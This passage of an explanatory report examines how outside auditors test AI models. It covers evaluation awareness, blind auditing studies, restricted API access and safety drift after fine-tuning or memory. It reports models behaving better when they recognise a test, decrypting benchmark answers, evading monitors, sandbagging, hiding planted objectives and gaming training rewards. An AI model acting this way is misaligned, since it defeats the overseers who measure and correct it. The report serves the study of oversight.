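A reasoning model's chain of thought sometimes includes a remark that the task looks like a test. These remarks are easy to count, but their frequency depends heavily on the model and the test. Heidari and colleagues used a language model to search 18,000 answers to the honesty benchmark for such remarks, and found even a weak sign in only 0.2% to 6.1% of them, depending on the model that wrote the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

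Developers report higher rates in some safety tests. Claude Opus 4.7 made such remarks in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during training for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Such remarks have already led people to discard results. Anthropic said it withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had so often identified them as tests that the company didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator also declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

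A model's failure to remark on being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment, the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would make such a remark. The correlation was never stronger than 0.19, and for most of the models it was no stronger than for a random direction in the activations. OpenAI has warned that reasoning about oversight may not stay readable in a model's written reasoning as training continues.

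### Acting differently because of it

Auditors need to know whether recognizing a test changes what a model does, and in one clear case it did. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of a web research test in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Its score on those questions measured some impressive skills, but not the ability to answer a user's question from ordinary web pages.

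A model that recognizes a test could also look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but dishonest shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when an added line in the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

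This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Both versions were tests, so neither rate measures behavior in real use. The added line might also have worked as a hint to behave well. Still, a drop of 27 points is large enough to justify repeating the experiment on other tasks.

The most recent figures from a developer come from Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that the model's internal activity links its recognition that it is being tested to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. A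 judge's reading of the activations can suggest that this recognition mattered, but establishing how much requires comparing the model's behaviour with and without it.

Anthropic reported in June that such remarks had become much more common in another recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, and that the model's activations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had seen "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

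Experiments that change the written remarks have given mixed results. In work by OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, removing reasoning about being tested made models act covertly against their instructions more often, and adding it made them do so less often. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises a study in which Knecht and colleagues added or removed such remarks in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on the answers. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be right.

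Knecht and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat every suspicion a model states as proof that the test is invalid. It is weaker evidence that recognising a test has no effect, because a model may respond to the signs of a test without writing about them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites a study in which models that had learned about evaluations during training sometimes behaved more safely without mentioning a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

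Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave more safely. Abdelnabi and Salem altered activations related to tests and found that the size and direction of the change in behaviour varied between models. A model might behave worse in a simulation because its actions there have no real consequences. Models can also be made to underperform on purpose, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities doesn't prove that the model lacks them.

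### Limiting the claim to what the test supports

Vishwarupe and colleagues' framework, published in May 2026, starts from the difference in behaviour and leaves aside what the model has recognised. They define the Evaluation Differential for a property such as the rate of rule-breaking:

$$\text{ED} = P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{use}}$$

Here *P* is the average score for the property, first in test-like conditions and then in conditions that resemble real use.

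An auditor can't tell from an overall average whether a model behaves differently in tests and in use. Suppose one model follows a rule in every test-like case and in no realistic case, while another follows it half the time in both. If the auditor mixes equal numbers of the two kinds of case, both models score 50%, however many cases there are. Most benchmarks contain only test-like cases, so the first model would score 100% on them.

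Whether a claim about a model holds depends on how much its behavior differs between tests and real use. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' invented example, a model breaks the rules in 5% of tests, and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in real use. If other evidence suggests that testing lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate would be 25% and the claim would be false, even though the test result was well within the limit. The table gives their four categories.

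| Category | Typical claim | What an auditor can still report |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | "The model can do this" | It did so in the test |
| Degraded | "It does this 5% of the time" | 5% in tests, with a rough range for real use at best |
| Inverted | "It does this at most 10% of the time" | The limit held in tests but probably fails in real use |
| Undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the difference | The test result, with no conclusion about real use yet |

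TRACE is a proposed audit for putting a claim into a category. The auditor states the claim exactly, builds test-like and realistic versions of the same tasks, and asks people who don't know which is which to sort them. The model then completes both versions. If its behaviour differs, the auditor removes the suspicious features one at a time to find out which ones matter, and rewrites the claim to fit the result. Black-box access is enough for the basic comparison.

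Vishwarupe and colleagues applied this only to published reports and made no new measurements. The realistic version is still a test, and if the model recognises both versions as tests, the measured difference could be zero even if it behaves quite differently in real use. TRACE can therefore show that a claim is too broad, but a result of zero supports the claim only as far as the realistic version resembles real use.

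OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. It reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may only be better at recognising the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and tells readers to consider the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

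### Making tests more realistic

The most obvious response is to remove the signs of a test. Some benchmarks have many of them. In Li and colleagues' study, three frontier models gave some benchmarks average scores above 0.83, where 1 means that every question pointed to a test. An auditor of the screening service could replace neat, invented résumés with ones that have uneven formatting, gaps in employment and irrelevant details, then ask the model again whether they look like a test.

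A lower AUC would be encouraging, but even one close to 0.5 wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose that 5% of real conversations contain something that no test can imitate, such as months of correspondence with a real company, and that the model can't tell the other 95% from tests. Counting a tie as half, the AUC would be

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525$$

A model that is barely better than guessing at telling tests from real use could still behave differently in one real conversation in twenty. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, describe the extreme case, a model that behaves well until it is sure that it is in real use. Realistic tests would never catch such a model, because it would behave well whenever it had any doubt. They suggest making real use look more like a test, so that the model is never sure, but this is only a proposal so far.

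Developers could also keep descriptions of their tests out of the training data. Cam (2026) recommends exploring this in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*. A model that has never read about a benchmark should be less likely to recognise it, though Cam says the case for this approach rests largely on intuition and conceptual argument. An outside auditor would have trouble checking that a company had kept the descriptions out.

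### Testing on real tasks

Another response is to base tests on requests that users have already made. OpenAI did this for ordinary chat by simulating past ChatGPT conversations, and has since extended the method to tasks that involve tools. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent, Codex, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence about everyday coding at OpenAI than invented dilemmas would provide.

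Simulations that start from real conversations still differ from actual use, partly because an earlier model has usually written some of the messages. Li and colleagues had each model rewrite up to nine of the most recent messages, but the earlier model still affected how much the conversation looked like a test. They recommend using conversations that involved a model from the same family as the one being tested. If the model uses tools, software may also have to imitate the tools' replies, which could introduce new clues that the conversation is a test.

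Some situations, such as a chance to do serious damage without detection, have also rarely come up in past tasks. To test what a model would do in one, an auditor has to invent it, and the model can more easily recognise an invented situation as a test.

For some services, an outsider can avoid much of the problem by testing the live system. To check for hiring bias, an auditor could submit fictitious applications through an employer's normal website, a few at a time, so that they reach the screening model the same way as everyone else's. The model would then run with its real system prompt, filters and surrounding software, and only the content of the applications could give the test away. This method is much less suitable for sabotage, since nobody should test for sabotage on a system where it could succeed.

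### Watching the model after release

Monitoring a model in real use doesn't depend on how well a test imitates that use. OpenAI now monitors all the work GPT-6 Astra does for outside users with tools, looking for signs that the model is acting against the users' intentions or its own rules. This could reveal failures no one thought to test for, and the volume of real use makes rare failures more likely to appear.

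Monitoring finds a failure only after it has begun, and only if the monitor recognises it. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and that Astra sometimes evaded its internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain sabotage tasks. These tests don't show that Astra evades monitors without such instructions, but they do mean that a month without alerts is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would be with a more reliable monitor. An outside auditor would therefore need to know how many planted failures the monitor catches, as well as how many alerts it raised.

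Some failures can't be seen in any single case. A monitor that reads one rejected job application at a time may find every decision defensible, even if the service rejects one group more often. The employer could compare rejection rates across thousands of real applicants, but those applicants differ in experience and qualifications, so a gap wouldn't by itself establish bias. To isolate the effect of a name, someone has to go back to testing the service with pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

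## What does access beyond prompts and answers add?

An auditor could show that the screening service treats names differently by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name. But the auditor couldn't determine from the service's answers alone whether the model, a filter or the operator's system prompt caused the difference, or whether a particular rejection was a close decision or a clear one.

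### The kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. For each kind, the table gives a question about the screening service that an auditor with that access could answer.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen prompts | Does the service shortlist equally qualified men and women at different rates? |
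| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Was this particular rejection a near-tie? |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further | Can a little extra training bring back an ability that the developer tried to remove? |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the results of internal tests | Did the developer know about the problem before release? |

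Token probabilities are most useful under greedy decoding, where repeating a prompt seldom shows how close the model came to a different output. An auditor can have documents without the weights, or the reverse, so access to documents isn't a level above access to the weights.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the company's computers but can't copy the weights. OpenAI already offered a limited form of this when it let customers train GPT-3.5 further through its public interface.

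### What public interfaces no longer allow

For most outsiders, black-box access means whatever the company's public interface accepts and returns, and several companies have narrowed this.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out on 7 October. A request can return an error if it prefills the start of the model's answer or sets the temperature, top_p or top_k. The last two settings restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. The interface also leaves out the text of the model's reasoning unless the user asks for a summary. On Claude Opus 5.5, users can't turn reasoning off.

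Google has made similar changes. Its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* both state that the service ignores custom values for temperature, top_p and top_k. This is worse for an auditor than an error message, because a test program that sets the temperature to zero would run normally, and an auditor who hadn't read the documentation would wrongly report that the results came from greedy decoding. Google also tells users of its newer Flash and Flash-Lite models to remove prefilled turns.

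The evidence about OpenAI comes mostly from its customers. A table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, indicates that the company's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts them when reasoning is off. APIYI, which resells access to models, found that GPT-6 Astra rejects the temperature setting.

Log-probabilities are disappearing too. Another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying they "are not supported with reasoning models", though one user still got some from GPT-5.1. Google introduced them for Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025, when Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". A user later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return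 them, while the older 2.5 Flash still did. Another user asked why a newer Google interface lacked them, and a reply, apparently from Google staff, said this was intended (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*).

Each loss disables particular audit methods.

| Feature | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Temperature setting | Greedy decoding, and comparing a model's most probable answer with its sampled ones |
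| Log-probabilities | Most membership inference tests, the test for a benchmark's published order, and scoring multiple-choice answers by probability |
| Prefill | Lau and colleagues' test for whether a dataset was in the training data, and forcing a model past its usual opening words |
| Visible reasoning | Counting remarks about being tested, and comparing stated reasons with decisions |
| Reasoning switched off | Bruckner's fingerprints, which use one-word answers given without reasoning |

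Editing a past conversation has become harder as well. On Claude Fable 5.2, a request fails if the user changes an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, it also changed how its service keeps reasoning after such edits. If an auditor changed only the applicant's name in a long conversation and replayed it without the later reasoning, the replay would differ from the original in more than the name.

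Auditors may lose the most when a model's reasoning is hidden. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gave an auditing program models with planted clinical biases, and measured how often each model's written reasoning openly used the bias when it chose a biased answer. This rate correlated closely (0.79) with how well the program did using queries alone. The biases that auditors could find by asking questions were mostly ones that the models stated in their reasoning.

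The companies may have had reasons unrelated to auditing for these changes. Prefill also helps attackers get round a model's safeguards, and competitors can train their own models on visible reasoning. Auditors of open-weight models still have every feature in the table, but auditors of closed models now often have to ask the company for features that any customer could once use.

### The case for opening the model, and the objections

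Casper and colleagues argue that an audit meant to give strong assurance needs white-box and outside-the-box access. One reason is that access to the weights makes it much easier to search for failures. The auditor can calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the input would raise the score of an unwanted answer, and use them to guide the search instead of trying prompts blindly. Attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind of search on open-weight models and then trying the results on the closed ones.

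An auditor with full access can also test the parts of a system separately. For example, the auditor could switch off the filter that caused most of Claude Opus 4.7's refusals in Weidener and colleagues' tests.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects a model of sycophancy, specifically of adjusting its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of this. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do so, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, because its activations don't contain that information. But the auditor can try only some classifiers, so their failure isn't conclusive. Success wouldn't prove sycophancy either, since a model's activations might contain information about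 a user's politics that doesn't affect its answers.

Companies have serious reasons to refuse this access. Anyone who obtained leaked weights could remove the model's safeguards, and an auditor who learns a company's training methods might later work for a competitor. Casper and colleagues respond with precedents from other industries. Financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. AI auditors could also work on site, in a secure room at the company. A company could also give auditors a mock model for developing tests, then run the finished tests on the real one.

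These arrangements cost money and don't remove every risk. Auditors have to travel to use a secure room. A remote interface needs to be flexible enough for unforeseen tests, but someone could use it to reconstruct the weights from outputs that seem harmless, such as weights multiplied by activations. Casper and colleagues describe designing such interfaces as an open research problem.

Another objection is that looking inside doesn't help. While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Several groups have since tested a similar claim.

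### Blind tests of auditors

In a blind test, researchers plant a known fault in a model and ask auditors who don't know about it to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an influential one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored it during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this objective. The teams had different levels of access, but four teams auditing one model are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

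Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a program built on Claude Haiku 4.5 so they could repeat the test thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. The program investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses. It counted as successful if any guess was right, so an auditor who had to commit to a single answer would do worse.

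| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat plus writing the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Chat plus prefill | 51.6% |
| Chat plus "honesty steering" (white-box) | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text that lacks the usual chat markers. Another method has the model write what the user might type next, which can reveal the sort of conversation it was trained on. A second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for these two methods and for prefill. When the auditing program had to use the methods by itself, it did no better than with chat.

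Honesty steering adds to the model's activations a pattern that researchers associate with honest answers. It did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the program wasted time on false leads.

The other white-box tools had mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Some individual gains were large. With chat alone, the program discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14 runs, though it succeeded in 15 with prefill and 15 with text completion.

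These results seem to support Google's position, with an important qualification. The three best tools are all black-box in that they need only inputs and outputs, but they also need more control over the input's format than an ordinary chat interface gives. Users of Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, can no longer rely on prefill. The most relevant score for an outsider with a narrowed public interface is therefore closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%.

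On the hardest group of models, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their groups best resembles a future model with a fault that nobody planted.

### What the tools read

A white-box tool that recovers a model's rule from its activations can also look useful when it adds nothing, because the model would describe the rule if prompted. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a test to control for this. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used up to four of ten facts about each case. A rule might, for instance, approve a car purchase depending on the price and the year. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third had no training in explanation.

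The auditing program received ten decisions by each model, with or without the output of one tool, and then predicted the model's other decisions. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's explanation, drawn out by prefill | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
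| Plus relevance patching (white-box) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features (white-box) | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision. It helped in all three groups, though asking the model worked better when its answers were truthful. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features with short text labels, did not help. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that gradients depend on how the model uses a fact, whereas most of the other tools mainly reflect which facts are in the prompt.

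They also prove a limit on what any white-box tool can add:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;\, W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here *Y* is the model's decision on a new case *X*, *W* the tool's output, *D* the decisions already observed and *V* the model's explanation. *I* is the information that *W* gives about *Y* once the auditor knows *X*, *D* and *V*. If the queries and the explanation already determine the decision, *I* is zero and so is the gain. Consistent with this, on models without a true explanation, relevance patching led by about ten points when the program was given only three decisions, and by less when it was given more.

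All these faults were planted by narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that arose naturally. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. The researchers gathered many such edits and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which ones changed a model's behaviour.

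Opus did no better with sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or a program that describes activations in plain language than with the transcript alone. Models from two other companies gave the same result. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. For edits that mattered, the plain-language descriptions stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

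The result from Karvonen and colleagues is a good reason to distrust an audit whose main evidence is a feature label. It is not an argument against white-box access in general, though, because they allowed the tools only to read activations, not to change them. If activations suggest that a screening model represents an applicant's age, an auditor who can query the model should change the age and count how many decisions change.

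### Training as a test

White-box access also lets an auditor train the model further, which may be more useful than reading its activations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on sandbagging, in which a model hides abilities it has. A team from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to identify those two.

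The second team spent 160 hours using prompts, transcripts and activation probes, and judged only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and accused all three honest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

Yet after training on a single correct answer from the relevant test, every underperforming model showed its full ability. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. That hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after training is the one that counts. The study had only one auditing team, and its models had been trained to underperform, which may be easier to undo than a tendency that develops by itself.

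### Why queries work so well on small clinical models

Queries have worked much better in medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight small models to predict how stroke patients would fare, using 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some made the risk jump abruptly at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could run code that queried the model, but couldn't see inside it.

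Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Repeated runs on the same model always agreed, so the result is better stated as 23 of 24 models. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found the flaw in all 24, though they knew which kinds of flaw to look for. The prompt also told Astra which three kinds of problem to report, so the test doesn't show how well it would detect an unexpected one.

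Astra also reported other problems, more for clean models (17.3 per run) than for flawed ones (10.0). Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something the model did do, but on a very small scale. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two clean neural networks. Its descriptions then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% with queries alone. Their earlier study of simulated patients, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), compared the two types of access more thoroughly and found that the ability to calculate mattered much more than the type of access. With a tool for running calculations, Astra recovered a planted relationship in all 27 runs with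 the weights and in all 12 with queries only, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. When it had to read the weights without the tool, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

Liu and Yang suggest that clinical models may be easier to describe because they have few inputs and respond smoothly to them. Twenty-five inputs form 300 pairs, and a program can check every pair for an unexpected interaction. By contrast, there are about 50 trillion ways to change two tokens in a 200-token prompt if each position has 50,000 possible tokens. Smoothness means that a few queries can trace a whole curve, because a patient's predicted risk at age 70 is a good guide to the risk at 71. A language model's response to a prompt can be less smooth, since adding the word "not" can reverse the answer.

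The queries were also unusually informative because each one returned the model's exact log-odds, a numerical measure of risk. This is close to grey-box access by Casper and colleagues' definitions, whereas a hosted language model might return only "reject". The planted flaws were also common enough to find without knowing where to look. The groups whose predicted risk was too low contained 6% to 13% of patients, while a hidden trigger phrase might not appear in a billion ordinary prompts.

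Queries did about as well as white-box tools, or better, on both kinds of model, but for different reasons. The clinical models are simple enough that queries reveal nearly everything about them. Queries leave much about language models hidden, and current tools for reading activations recover little of it. Better tools could change the result for language models, but they could add almost nothing for a model with 25 inputs.

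### The access auditors get

According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams usually have white-box access, trusted outside firms have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers, campaign groups and ordinary users usually have black-box access. In practice, even invited auditors have often had less access than this. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone beyond queries and limited documents. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues still described most outside testing as black-box.

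Much of this testing depends on the developer's consent. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release by agreement with the companies that make them, and a company can end the agreement. Casper and colleagues point out that a company that can choose its auditors' access has an incentive to keep it narrow, and they want every audit to state what access the auditor had. Failing to find a hidden objective is much weaker evidence if the auditor could only chat with the model than if the auditor could retrain it and read its training records.

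Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models without the developer's consent under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, either itself or through independent experts. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". How much an evaluation could establish will depend on the access the Commission requests. With an ordinary customer's interface, its experts would be limited by missing settings and hidden reasoning, as everyone else already is. An interface with log-probabilities, prefill and further training would let them run most of the tests described here.

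## What changes for the auditor when a model keeps learning after release?

However much access auditors have, their findings describe the model as it was during the test. If the model keeps learning, it may behave differently a week later. Adaptation is any lasting change that new data or use makes to the model's weights or stored memory after release. It takes four main forms.

| Form | What changes | Example in the screening service |
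|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by a customer | The weights, or a small set of added weights | An employer trains the model further on its own past decisions |
| Continued training by the developer | The weights, for all users | The developer adds a year of new text and releases the result |
| Weight updates during use | The weights, again and again | Recruiters' corrections feed into training every day |
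| Stored memory | Saved notes that software adds to later prompts | The service remembers that a recruiter dislikes career gaps |

A provider's routine changes are different because they don't require the model to learn anything. Facchini divides them into version drift, in which the provider delivers the same model differently (with a new filter, for example), and product drift, in which it replaces or withdraws the model. Learning and product drift can overlap. A developer that trains a model on users' conversations and releases the result under the old name has both adapted and replaced the model.

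Cursor, which makes programming software, updates the weights of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights to earn more reward, and tests the new version before releasing it.

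Composer has learned some bad habits through this process. The training program used to discard any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. An audit of an earlier version would not have covered either habit.

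### What happens to each part of a finding

When a model keeps learning after release, an audit finding applies to a sequence of model states. A model that changes every five hours goes through about 1,750 states a year. If the service also stores memories for each user, the sequence branches, and two recruiters may in effect be using different models.

When a model keeps learning after release, an auditor has to state when a property was measured and for which users. Suppose the gap in shortlisting rates between two groups of applicants is zero for new accounts and six percentage points for accounts with a year of memories. With equal numbers of each, the average gap is three points, which is not the gap for either kind of account.

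The inputs now include material the auditor didn't write. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the output of a model with memory as

$$y = \pi_\theta([x;\, M(x)])$$

where *x* is the new task, *M*(*x*) the memories that the software retrieves for it, and *π* the model with fixed weights *θ*. An auditor can send the same *x* to every account, but *M*(*x*) depends on each user's history, which is usually private.

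A test can also change the system. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store their refusals of harmful tasks, the agents behaved more safely but also refused more harmless requests. An auditor who sends hundreds of harmful requests to such an agent might therefore make it more cautious. Testing a separate copy avoids this. The risk is much smaller for a system like Composer's, where a few thousand audit calls would be a tiny share of the billions of tokens involved.

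A scoring method that worked on the original model may fail on the adapted one. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice science questions (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). The model then often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the safety classifier Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

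Tests give the auditor confidence only about the state of the model that was tested. After 10,000 tests of one state with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. If the auditor instead runs 1,000 tests on each of ten states, again with no failures, the same bound holds for their average failure rate, but the bound for each individual state is 0.3%. The next state has no bound unless something limits how much it can differ from the tested ones.

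### How fine-tuning changes safety

By 2024, researchers had reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards. Newer experiments confirm this, though it does not happen every time.

*SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The training hardly changed the model's score on a medical exam (52.5% before, 50.6% after), but its refusal rate on HarmBench's harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. An employer or hospital that checked only its medical skill would have missed the drop in refusals. A repair method that adjusts the weights layer by layer took less than five seconds and brought the refusal rate back towards its original level.

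General damage to the model doesn't fully explain why harmless fine-tuning can make it less safe. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared a harmless fine-tune with two random weight changes of the same size. The fine-tune raised the rate of unsafe answers by 14.1 percentage points in one training run. One random change raised the rate by 0.3 points and the other lowered it by 0.3, differences that could be chance. In another experiment, fine-tuning made a model better at summarising articles but raised its rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 4.5 points. The fine-tuned models examined in *DataShield* (2026) could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more inclined to comply, which offers a partial explanation.

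Medical fine-tuning has had mixed effects on safety in other studies. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their medical versions and found that average safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that, of five families of medical models, one was consistently safer than its originals, three were less safe, and in one the effect depended on the model's size.

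Vishnubhotla and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that safety does not simply decline with further training. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless datasets with several training settings, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts after each of five passes through the data. On the four datasets with checkable answers, harmful responses generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, Qwen-3-4B was safer, and only Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average. An auditor who stopped testing after the second pass would have reached a different conclusion from one who tested the final version, which customers would probably use.

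The choice of measure matters too, because a model can stop refusing without giving harmful help. The clinical assistant began to explain how to make illegal substances, but answered another harmful request by repeating a stock sentence about regulations. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that trivial changes to the training set-up could noticeably change the safety results, so an audit of one fine-tuned copy is a poor guide to the next.

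### How memory changes safety with fixed weights

Zhao and colleagues gave seven models memories of harmless tasks only, such as navigating websites. They then measured how often the models carried out harmful tasks on three benchmarks. The rate rose in all 21 comparisons.

To test whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that two of the models carried out in this experiment.

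| Model and benchmark | No memories | Memories | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web tasks (BrowserART) | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, web tasks | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o, household tasks (SafeAgentBench) | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household tasks | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |

The content of the memories therefore seems to matter much more than their length. Most described how to complete a task, and few included a reason to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made GPT-4o's behaviour worse.

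*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) found a larger effect in a programming agent that used Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent summarised its experience from three rounds of ordinary coding problems, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests that led to working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

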